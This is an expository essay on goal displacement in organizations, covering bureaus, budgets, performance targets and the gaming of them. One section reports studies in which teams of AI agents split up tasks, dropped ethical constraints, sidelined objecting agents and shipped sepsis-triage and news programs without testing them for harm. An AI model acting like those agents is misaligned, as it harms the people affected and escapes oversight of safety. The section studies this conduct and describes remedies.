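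In this account, an organization may outlive its purpose even if nobody particularly wants it to. The organizer wants a salary, the widow who comes to play cards wants company, and the person who buys the vitamins wants to feel well. The organization lasts as long as enough people have ordinary reasons like these to keep coming. A researcher who saw only the membership records might conclude that the members were devoted to the Townsend organization, when many of them would have been just as happy at another club.

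An organization can threaten its own survival by achieving its goal. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later renamed the March of Dimes, lost most of its reason to exist in 1955, when a polio vaccine proved successful. The sociologist David Sills studied its volunteers in a 1957 book. By then, as Tolbert and Hiatt recount, the foundation had full-time staff, long-term contracts for facilities and extensive experience managing volunteers. Instead of closing, it took up birth defects, a much broader problem that it was less likely to solve.

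Tolbert and Hiatt think studies of this kind imply that leaders change the goal to keep the organization going. The breadth of the new goal fits this suspicion, because a charity that fights birth defects will not soon run out of work. But the foundation's earlier conduct is strong evidence against the idea that survival had become its purpose. It had paid for the research behind the vaccine and for the field trial that showed the vaccine worked. An organization that valued its own survival above the defeat of polio would have had good reason to spend the money on something else.

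Goal succession is therefore the better description. The foundation announced its new goal publicly, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. Its fundraising network would have taken years to rebuild, which is a good reason to find another use for it. The staff probably also wanted to keep their jobs, but this does not make the decision illegitimate. A stronger case for displacement would need evidence that the leaders, to keep the foundation open, had rejected a better use of the money, such as passing it to a charity that knew more about birth defects.

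### How often do organizations die?

Researchers chose to study these organizations because they found them interesting, so the cases cannot show how common it is for an organization to outlive its purpose. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman looked for a more general answer in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 agencies that existed within American federal departments in 1923, he found that 148, or about 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. Their death rate was roughly half the failure rate of American businesses.

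Kaufman's design missed the deaths of agencies founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, because they were on neither list. The Works Progress Administration, for example, employed millions of people during the Depression but lasted only from 1935 to 1943. Also, many agencies on the 1923 list had already survived their early years, when an organization often has few allies and little to show for its work.

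David Lewis avoided these problems in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following federal agencies from their creation. Of those created between 1946 and 1997, 62 per cent had ended. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end when politicians who opposed them took power. The two studies cover different periods and different kinds of agency, so their figures are not directly comparable. Lewis's design is much better for estimating how long a new agency will last, and his result undermines the popular belief that government agencies almost never end. That belief helped to justify sunset laws, which close agencies unless legislators renew them.

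Neither figure measures goal displacement. An agency that forecasts the weather may last a century because people still need forecasts, and one that closes after five years may have spent all five trying to stay open. To connect survival with displacement, a researcher would have to show that an agency continued after its work was no longer useful, or that it gave up useful work in order to survive.

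The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection favours organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Such organizations reproduce the same structure from day to day, which also makes them slow to change. The older organizations in a population may therefore be rigid because the more changeable ones have disappeared. Even a strong link between caution and long life would not show that anyone had chosen survival as a goal.

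Suppose a region has 20 cautious charities and 80 bold ones. Each year 2 per cent of the cautious charities and 10 per cent of the bold ones close. After twenty years, about 13 cautious charities and 10 bold ones remain. The cautious share has risen from a fifth to more than half, although no charity has changed its behaviour and no director has come to value survival more. Someone who studied only the survivors might wrongly conclude that charities become more cautious as they age.

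This explanation works only if organizations die fairly often, so it is more plausible with Lewis's figures than with Kaufman's. It also applies only to differences between organizations. Michels described one party, the SPD, that became more cautious over several decades, and the closure of other parties could not have caused that. But a similar process can take place among a party's members. Socialists who disliked the SPD's caution could leave, as Michels himself did in 1907, and each departure left the party a little more cautious even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

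## How do budgets and departmental tasks become ends?

An organization can lose sight of its purpose even if nobody leaves or changes their mind, because hardly anyone in it works on the purpose directly. The food bank's director has to divide the work of relieving hunger among teams that collect donations, pack them and drive the vans. If the collectors bring in two tonnes of tinned peaches, they have succeeded by their own standard, even though the packers have run out of shelves and the households needed something more filling.

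The American social scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of organizations around this kind of division in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He described a means-ends chain, in which each goal is an end for the people below it and a means for those above. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes Simon's example of a foreman in a public park. The foreman chooses between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up, but the law and society set the standards for judging those options, such as how clean the park should look. Short grass is an end for the worker who mows it, while the foreman sees it as one means to a park that people enjoy.

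Simon thought organizations have to work like this because human reasoning is limited. People know only some of the consequences of a choice, can't fully anticipate how much those consequences will matter to them, and think of very few of the possible options. A smaller goal makes the decision manageable. According to TheorizeIt's online summary, *Administrative behavior, theory of*, people can evaluate an activity only against the goals above it, and delegating goals to separate units simplifies what each unit has to decide. The collectors at the food bank need only ask whether an offer would bring in more food. Someone else has to judge whether more food of that kind would leave fewer people hungry, but the director may have forgotten to assign that task to anyone.

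Simon called taking on such a goal "identification". People identify with a group, in his sense, when they compare their options by the consequences for that group. A sales manager could do this out of loyalty, or because they see only sales figures. Simon also observed that employees let the organization's decisions guide their work in return for pay and other incentives, which generally have no direct connection with the organization's objective. An employee can therefore pursue a subgoal competently for decades without caring about it.

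Elsewhere in the book, however, Simon describes identification as a process in which the organization's objectives, such as the service it provides or its own conservation, replace a person's own aims in decisions at work. This sounds closer to the change of sentiment that Merton had in mind, but Simon largely left it to psychologists to explain why behaviour persists once it has started.

Simon and James March took the argument further in a 1958 book, also called *Organizations*. They held that identification with groups is the main mechanism controlling what people in organizations attend to (quoted in Koumakhov 2016, *Simon on Social Identification*). Once a department has a subgoal, its members tend to notice whatever bears on it. They talk mostly to colleagues who share the task, and most of the information that reaches them concerns it. In March and Simon's account, employees can acquire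 a partial view simply by doing their jobs, unlike the agriculturalists in Selznick's Tennessee Valley study, who brought their interests with them.

### One steel company, several departments

If March and Simon were right, people would see a company from their own department's point of view even when they tried to think about the whole. DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested this in a short study, also published in 1958. They gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long business-school case about the Castengo Steel Company. Each executive wrote down the most important problem facing the firm, the one a new president should deal with first. The executives were on a training course where they had been told several times to think like the head of a company.

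Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other seventeen executives. Four of the five production executives thought the company needed to clarify its organization, compared with four of the other eighteen. Three of the five executives outside sales who named a sales problem were accountants. Dearborn and Simon explained that these three analysed the profitability of products and had close contact with the sales staff. That is probably right, but they arrived at this explanation after reading the answers, and similar explanations could have reconciled the theory with other results too.

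OpenStax's textbook chapter *Barriers to Accurate Social Perception* simplifies the result, saying that each kind of manager concentrated on problems in their own specialty and ignored others. The original figures are less clear-cut, and they come from very few people reading a single case.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the effect was real. James Walsh (1988) found little sign that managers' departmental backgrounds narrowed what they saw. In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) systematically repeated both his study and Dearborn and Simon's, and traced the disagreement to differences in procedure. Managers perceived a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to identify more, whereas Dearborn and Simon had asked for only one. A sales manager who names a factory problem when asked for a second one was evidently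 able to see it. Naming a sales problem first might still reflect devotion to selling, but ordinary limits on attention would produce the same answer.

Beyer and colleagues also found mostly negative relationships between managers' areas of experience and what they perceived, so experience may teach people what to overlook. A field study by Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that experience in particular functions had no effect on which changes top executives noticed in their organizations' surroundings. But watching the outside world is part of a top executive's job, so we can infer little from this result about a manager whose job is to run the warehouse.

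A department can also correctly answer the question it was given but miss the one that matters to the organization. *Executives' Perceptual Filters* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) describes how managers at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, told their sales staff to ask customers about the new electronic machines. The sales staff kept reporting that customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical calculators, even as the number of customers was falling fast. They did not ask people who had already bought an electronic calculator from another firm, because those people were no longer Facit's customers.

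People who do notice something outside their task may not pass it on. On the morning of the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in 1986, a crew inspecting ice on the shuttle and the launch pad noticed very low temperatures on the solid rocket boosters, one of which later failed and destroyed the shuttle. They did not report the temperatures because their assignment was ice, and surely not because they valued ice inspection more than the astronauts' lives. Starbuck and Milliken argue that organizations discourage subordinates from reporting things outside their responsibilities, and that superiors tend to ignore subordinates' messages anyway. But they warn against hindsight. NASA staff had bent the same rules and ignored the same channels of communication before earlier flights, and none of them called this a mistake when the shuttle came back.

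### The bureau that wants a larger budget

Officials may also understand the wider goal but still prefer a larger budget. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, modelled this in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He listed what senior officials might want, including salary, reputation, power and patronage, and argued that most of these increase with the size of the bureau's budget. Officials who want these things therefore have a reason to make the budget as large as they can.

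In the model, a legislature buys a service from a single bureau. The bureau knows how much each level of output is worth to the legislature, but the legislature does not know what the service costs to produce. This lets the bureau offer one level of output for one total budget, and the legislature must accept it or go without the service.

Suppose Q units of output are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and cost at least cQ + dQ² to produce, where a is larger than c. The first units are worth more than they cost, but each further unit is worth less and costs more than the one before. The efficient output maximizes benefit minus cost. At that point, one more unit would add as much to the cost as to the benefit, so a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, which gives Q = (a − c)/(2(b + d)).

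The bureau can ask for a budget equal to the entire benefit, because the legislature would then be no worse off than with no service at all. The budget it can obtain rises with output, so the bureau expands output until the budget only just covers the cost. At that limit, aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², and dividing both sides by Q gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d), which is twice the efficient output.

With a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1, the figures are as follows.

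| Output | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,275 | 825 | 450 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |
| 25 | 1,875 | 1,625 | 250 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |

The efficient output is 15 units, but the bureau produces 30. The last unit is worth about 40 and costs about 100. The first 15 units bring a gain of 450, and the losses on the next 15 cancel it.

The bureau produces double the efficient output only when the need to cover its costs limits production. Suppose the service were cheaper, with c = 20 and d = 0. The budget could then cover the cost of up to 80 units, but the benefit to the legislature peaks at 2,500, when output is 50 units. The bureau would stop there, only a quarter above the efficient output of 40. It would also receive 2,500 for work that could be done for 1,000, and would have to find a way to spend the difference.

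To the legislature, this looks like goal displacement. The service was a means to public benefit, and in the first example the bureau expands it until no net benefit remains. But nobody's values change, because Niskanen assumes that the officials wanted salary and standing from the start and seek a larger budget only to get them. Officials who sincerely believed in the service might ask for just as much money, so an inflated budget request does not show which motive was behind it.

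A small change in what officials want can make a large difference to output. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger suggested in 1974 that officials care about the money left after covering necessary costs, which they can spend on extra staff or pleasant offices. In the worked example, a bureau that cared only about this surplus would produce 15 units, where the surplus is largest, and keep the full 450. The bureau's output would be exactly right, but the legislature would gain nothing. Niskanen later accepted that it was better to assume officials pursue this surplus than the total budget. Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in 1983 that Niskanen had also made the legislature too passive. It could, for example, ask the bureau what different levels of output would cost before revealing how much it was willing to pay.

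Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, agreed that officials act in their own interest but denied that this makes them want large budgets. A budget increase benefits many people in the bureau, including those who did not work for it, so each official has a reason to leave the effort to others. Senior officials have the most influence, but they gain little from money that the bureau passes on to contractors or other public bodies. Dunleavy argued that they would rather shape the bureau into a small, elite office close to ministers, with interesting work and few risks.

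Patrick Dunleavy's bureau-shaping model predicts that senior officials will sometimes help to shrink their own departments. Britain's Next Steps programme, which began in 1988, fits this prediction. It moved the running of many public services into separate agencies, while policy advice stayed with the central departments. Officials who willingly gave up staff and money for better work must have placed little or no value on the budget for its own sake.

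In *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected the evidence on Niskanen's theory that officials seek the largest budget they can get. Officials do usually ask for larger budgets, but the evidence that they push for the largest possible one is weaker. The evidence that they are motivated by pay and promotion is also weaker, because officials whose budgets grew did not reliably earn more or win faster promotion. People who know their field well and can see how much work remains would also be expected to ask for more money.

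### Money that expires

A deadline can make officials appear to spend for the sake of spending. American federal agencies generally lose the right to commit much of their money when the financial year ends on 30 September, and Congress may give them less next time if a lot is left over. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or almost 9 per cent of the annual total.

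The rush alone does not prove waste, because an agency that can't predict its needs is wise to keep some money back, and it will have some left in September if no emergency arises. The quality of the projects is better evidence of waste. Liebman and Mahoney found that information technology projects started at the end of the year had substantially lower ratings. The odds of a lower rating were roughly two to six times higher for projects from the last week.

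Even a poor project can make sense to the officials who approve it. In late September, just before the fiscal year ends, their choice may be between a mediocre computer system and none. Officials who care about their agency's work will buy the mediocre system. The legislature would prefer them to return the money, but they gain nothing by doing so.

Letting an agency keep its unspent money removes the reason to hurry, so it works as a devaluation test. The Department of Justice had special permission to carry over some funds for information technology, and its year-end projects did not show the same fall in quality. This is only one department, and it may have differed from the others in other respects. But the result is what we would expect if officials were responding to the deadline rather than valuing spending for its own sake.

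### Dividing the work among AI agents

When a person moves into a department, their values may change along with their tasks, and an outside observer will struggle to separate the two changes. Researchers can separate them in AI agents by giving the same trained model either a whole job or one part of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten of the tasks, the agents were consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten on real cases in which American regulators had acted against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had achieved through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software.

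The main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" describing how its models should behave. Across the 12 tasks, teams on average met the business goals better than single agents did but followed the guidelines less well. On the consulting tasks, where a grader scored proposals against the constitution from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

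The grader was itself a language model and might have been giving higher scores to cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72.

The transcripts suggest a cause that Simon would have recognized. When a manager agent split up the job, constraints that it did not write into a subtask tended to be lost. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those responsible for financial projections or web searches did their part without considering ethics. In one software task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, but the most popular articles were often misinformation. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines,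 but teams almost never did.

Narrow tasks and the exclusion of objectors were both causes. When some consultants objected or refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and kept working on the proposal. The objectors kept their views but lost their influence on it. Similarly, the SPD became more cautious when its radicals left.

The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and in one of the software tasks, but it remained just as large in the news task. Two of OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had less room to fall in a team.

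In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes with five Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to 1,000 dollars or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to miss. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost to 1,445 dollars even if nobody else was treated.

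Programs written by teams of one project manager and eight programmers missed more sepsis cases than programs written by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about 5 with the remaining two. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its result on one task reliably predicted how a team would behave on another.

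Nobody retrained a model between the two conditions, so the loss must have come from how the teams divided the work and from the accompanying instructions. If each member would have acted differently alone, it is also hard to say where a team's goal is located. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, partly because an agent that takes on unassigned work can also be dangerous, so the programmers were not simply being careless.

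Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

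That calculation relies on another language model, which read the transcripts and recorded what the agents did. It already had the number of patients each program had missed, which could have made it more likely to find negligence in the worst runs. The researchers told it to support every entry with a quotation, which limits this bias but may not remove it. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

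Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the gap between teams and a single agent. The most reliable remedy was for the project manager to write a document stating what the whole system had to achieve for safety, and to make one programmer responsible for achieving it, with authority to change anybody's code. Appointing this safety lead brought testing and repairs back towards the level of a single agent. The document alone had little effect on how often teams tested the program or discovered harm, but it seems to have made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the job.

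## How do performance measures become ends?

Managers who can't watch all of their staff's work often count part of it, and a count can narrow what people do as much as a job description can. Peter Blau saw this at the state employment agency whose receptionists bent the appointment rules. The agency's purpose was to find work for unemployed people, but at first it judged its interviewers mainly by how many interviews they held. Interviewers scored better by keeping meetings short than by spending an afternoon telephoning employers about one client, so they saw many people but found jobs for few of them.

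The agency later began to count placements as well, so interviewers had to get clients into jobs to look good. They worked harder at this but concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place, a practice researchers call "creaming". Someone with a useful trade and a recent reference might need only one phone call, whereas someone who had been out of work for years could take up a whole morning and add nothing to the figures. Some interviewers also hid job openings from their colleagues so they could fill them with their own clients.

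Blau's book on the agency began as a dissertation under Merton. According to Scott and Calhoun's *Peter Michael Blau*, he systematically recorded how the staff dealt with one another, instead of relying only on informal observation and interviews. Because of this, his study is good evidence of what these interviewers did, though one agency can't show how common such behaviour is. V. F. Ridgway collected similar cases in a 1956 article, which Martin summarizes in *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*. For example, investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of each month they picked quick, easy cases and left more urgent ones waiting.

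### Two laws and a folly

The American psychologist Donald Campbell drew a general lesson from cases like these in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, a paper he circulated in the mid-1970s (Campbell, 1979). Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". These two effects are separate. A clerk who invents interviews makes the figures false, while one who rushes real interviews keeps the figures accurate but gives clients a worse service.

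Both kinds of damage appear in Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also bargain with a burglar they had caught in the act. The more old burglaries he confessed to, the lighter his sentence. These confessions raised the rate, but the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed.

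Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. Officials took elaborate precautions to keep the vote count honest and very few to protect the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because few people had a reason to falsify it. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. Campbell admitted that the evidence for his law was mostly anecdotal. Some indicators in regular use, such as the cost-of-living index, also seemed to him fairly resistant to corruption, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

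Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the early 1970s, British officials tried to use a past relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and it broke down. This can happen without anyone cheating. At the food bank, hunger may have fallen for years as the number of parcels rose, because volunteers delivered them to households in need. If the director then sets a target for parcels, volunteers may deliver extra ones to households that already have enough, and the old relationship will no longer hold.

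Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is stronger than Goodhart's own claim that a regularity tends to collapse, since such a regularity may still hold well enough to be useful. Both laws have since become starting points for a general theory of proxy failure.

Kerr's 1975 article shifted attention to the people who design the rewards. Its title calls it a "folly" to reward one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will not neglect their teaching, but reward them almost entirely for research. A professor who hurries through lectures to get back to the laboratory is responding sensibly to those rewards.

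Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organizations often have to serve contradictory goals, so rewards that look inconsistent may be wiser than they seem. A university may want both research and teaching, and count on professors' consciences to protect the teaching. This is a fair objection to calling every such arrangement a mistake, but it requires evidence that the people in charge intended the compromise. A similar dispute arose in Texarkana, where a school programme paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and the contract may well have said so.

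### A bonus for half the job

A bonus can do harm even if it is based on an accurate measure and nobody cheats. Austin (1996) explains in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* that the value of work depends on both how much effort people make and how they divide it. For example, Blau's interviewers could achieve nothing by questioning job seekers, however earnestly, if nobody contacted employers.

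The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. In the simplest version of their model, an employee spends m hours on a task the employer can measure and u hours on one the employer can't. The burden of the work, C(m + u), depends only on the total hours, so an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other. The employer pays a fixed wage w plus a bonus of b for each hour of the measured task, and the employee chooses the hours that maximize w + bm − C(m + u).

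Suppose the employee spends some time on the unmeasured task. Moving one hour from it to the measured task raises the employee's pay by b but leaves total hours, and therefore the burden, unchanged. The same is true of every further hour, so any bonus, however small, drives effort on the unmeasured task to zero. With no bonus, the employee gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work for a flat wage because, up to a point, they don't mind working.

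At the food bank, the measured task might be packing parcels and the unmeasured one helping families to claim welfare payments. Suppose an employee who spends m hours packing and u hours helping with claims bears a burden of (m + u − 8)²/2, and so is content to work eight hours on a flat wage. Each task brings the town a benefit of ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, in the same units as pay. With a bonus of 1 for each hour of packing, the employee works a ninth hour, stopping when the burden of further work rises as fast as the pay.

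| Pay | Hours packing | Hours on welfare claims | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Flat wage plus bonus | 9 | 0 | 30 |

The employee works longer and packs more than twice as many parcels, but the town is worse off. The employee would have to pack for 16 hours for the parcels alone to be worth as much as four hours of each task. If the help with welfare claims were worthless, the bonus would be a good idea, because packing for nine hours instead of eight would raise the benefit from about 28.3 to 30, which is more than the extra burden of 0.5.

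The drop to exactly zero depends on the assumption that every hour is equally tiring. Real employees may get bored with packing and welcome an hour at the advice desk. They may also care about the families enough to give up the bonus to help them. The model more reliably predicts the direction of change, which is away from whatever the employer doesn't count. The employee in the model never comes to value parcels, and would stop favouring them when the bonus ended.

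### The Texas pupils who did not count

Schools have many aims that are hard to measure, and some of their measures can be manipulated. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal Displacement*, studied Texas school districts that excused certain pupils from standardized tests, hoping to raise the pass rate. They call it goal displacement when officials maximize an output whether or not this is the best way to achieve the social result it represents. They call deliberate manipulation of the output organizational cheating, and found that such cheating was associated with scarce resources and extreme task demands.

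This makes sense, because a district with little money and a hard job will struggle to raise its pass rate by teaching better. But such a district may also have more pupils with good reasons to miss the test, such as a serious disability or very little English, so a link between hardship and exemptions could arise partly without cheating.

*Tinkering Toward Accolades* (Cullen and Reback, 2006) dealt with much of this difficulty by comparing groups of pupils within the same school. Starting in 1993, Texas gave each school one of four public ratings, from "low-performing" to "exemplary", which could affect the school's funding and how closely the state regulated it. To earn a given rating, a school usually needed a high enough pass rate among all its pupils and among each of four groups (white, Hispanic, black and economically disadvantaged pupils), unless a group was very small. The state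 left some pupils out of the calculation, including many in special education, to avoid penalizing schools for taking them.

A school where 68 of 100 pupils would pass falls short of a 70 per cent threshold. If it exempts three pupils who would have failed, 68 of 97 pass, just over 70 per cent, and the school earns the higher rating although no pupil has learned more. The same exemptions would be much less useful to a school already well above the threshold, so Cullen and Reback could test whether exemptions rose where they were most useful.

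Their first test covered 11,026 school-years (one school in one year) between 1995 and 1998. When a group's expected pass rate was low enough to hold the school back, its exemption rate rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to other groups in the school. Allowing each group in each school its own trend raised the estimate to 1.7 points. With those trends included, the rise was 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for black pupils, with no similar effect for white pupils. The state had set separate standards for each group so that schools would try to improve all of them, but the standards also gave schools a reason to exempt pupils from particular groups.

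The second test was whether whole schools responded when exemptions became more useful to them than the year before. A school in this position was 1.6 percentage points more likely to raise its exemption rate, or 3.4 points if it was aiming at the same rating as before. These differences are small, since slightly fewer than half of all schools raised their rate in a given year. Most of the effect came from exemptions for special education and absences. A larger incentive made schools more likely to raise their rate, but they did not raise it by more.

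Cullen and Reback call this a moderate degree of strategic behaviour, which seems right. The share of black pupils who passed the mathematics test rose from 41 to 73 per cent between 1994 and 1998, and exemptions are unlikely to explain much of that rise, especially as the overall exemption rate fell after 1995. The figures also do not show what any particular teacher intended. A teacher who refers a struggling pupil to special education may sincerely think it will help, but sincere concern for pupils would not normally depend on how close the school is to a threshold.

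Cullen and Reback review other studies with similar findings. David Figlio found that Florida schools gave low-scoring pupils longer suspensions when they got into trouble close to the tests, and that the pattern was stronger in the tested grades. In Texas, Donald Deere and Wayne Strayer found that the number of special education pupils taking the tests rose while their scores didn't count towards the rating, then fell once the state began to count them.

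### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals are a harder case, because their targets measured something patients cared about. In 2001 the government began to publish hospital star ratings, which depended heavily on waiting times. Twelve hospitals received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Critics called the policy "targets and terror". Over the next few years, the government cut the longest permitted wait for a planned admission from 18 months to 6. It also told emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours of arrival.

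*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, 2006) documents how hospitals gamed targets, drawing largely on audits, inspections and evidence to Parliament. Auditors found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Some emergency departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock for the four-hour target started only when they came in. In the most serious case, the Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Clinical incident reports suggested that at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result.

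The Bristol case closely resembles the multitask model, with new appointments as the measured task and follow-up as the unmeasured one. The patients who were harmed had already seen a doctor, so officially they were no longer waiting.

Bevan and Hood also reported large improvements. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. Their evidence shows that some hospitals gamed the targets, but not how much of the improvement was genuine, because auditors had visited only some of the hospitals and could not count cheating they didn't detect.

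In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied hospitals' emergency waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and found dramatic improvements. They tested statistically whether hospitals had achieved these by neglecting work that the waiting-time target didn't cover, or by making waits look shorter than they were, and found no evidence of either. This design is much better than a collection of scandals for judging what happened in hospitals generally. It is less suited to finding serious harm confined to a few places, and it can detect only harm that shows up in the data.

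Waiting times might have fallen without the targets, since the government was also spending much more on health. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2010) compares England with Scotland, which had a similar health service and rising budgets but did not adopt the same harsh regime. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland. The study found no sign that English hospitals had taken effort away from less closely monitored work, or that patients left hospital in worse health. This is good evidence that the targets shortened waits, provided that no other difference between the two countries explains the change. It is weaker evidence about emergency departments, because the study concerned planned treatment.

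Later research found that the four-hour target both distorted doctors' behaviour and helped patients. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye reported in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) that doctors hurried to deal with patients just before the four hours ran out, which looks like goal displacement. They estimated that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and led doctors to admit more of them to hospital, some perhaps only to stop the clock. They also estimated that it reduced deaths among these patients by 14 per cent, and the shorter waits seemed to be the main reason.

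These findings are compatible. Managers at a few hospitals falsified records or sacrificed patients whom the targets didn't cover, while most hospitals treated people sooner. The emergency department target also stayed fairly close to its purpose, since emergency patients usually benefit from seeing a doctor quickly. In contrast, a Texas pupil gained nothing when his school raised its pass rate by leaving him out.

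### When the count changes

Incentives are enough to explain all of these cases. Blau's interviewers wanted good evaluations, Texas schools wanted good ratings, and hospital managers wanted to keep their jobs. Some of these people probably disliked what they were doing. Bevan and Hood describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the government's goals but will manipulate the figures if they have a reason and an opportunity. Such a manager may want patients to get well as much as an honest colleague does, but be more afraid of a zero-star rating.

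Changes to the measures provide rough devaluation tests. When the employment agency began to count placements, its interviewers shifted their attention to them. If they had come to value interviews for their own sake, they would have shifted less readily. Texas schools likewise changed which pupils they tested once the state changed whose scores counted. In 2010 a new British government lowered England's four-hour emergency target from 98 to 95 per cent of patients, and over the next few years performance fell towards the new figure. Tighter budgets and busier departments may explain part of that decline, but we would not expect it if managers had come to value the old target for its own sake.

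In each case, people changed their behaviour when a different measure was rewarded, which suggests that they valued the measure mainly for the reward. But this doesn't rule out surrogation, because an interviewer who had mistaken the number of interviews for good service could later make the same mistake about placements.

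## Do people come to value the measure, or only the reward for meeting it?

Suppose a donor starts paying the food bank's director a bonus for every hundred parcels handed out, and the count rises. The director may only want the money, or may have stopped distinguishing parcels from relief and so take a higher count to mean less hunger. Or the director may have come to want parcels to go out whether or not they relieve hunger. As long as the bonus lasts and the parcels reach hungry people, the director would behave the same way in all three cases.

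They behave differently once circumstances change. The table takes each motive on its own.

| What drives the director | The bonus ends | Parcels stop relieving hunger, and the director finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting the reward | Effort falls | Effort continues as long as the bonus does |
| Confusing parcels with relief | Effort continues | Effort falls once the director grasps the difference |
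| Valuing parcels for their own sake | Effort continues | Effort continues |

Organizations run the first of these tests by accident whenever they stop paying people to meet a measure. But a director who only ever wanted fewer hungry households would also keep sending parcels after the bonus ended, because the parcels still help. Continued effort is good evidence of attachment to the measure only if the measure no longer serves the goal, or if something else would serve it better.

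The confused director still wants to relieve hunger but mistakes the measure for that goal, an error called surrogation. Merton claimed that what officials value changes, but accounting researchers have mostly studied this kind of confusion.

### Mistaking the score for the strategy

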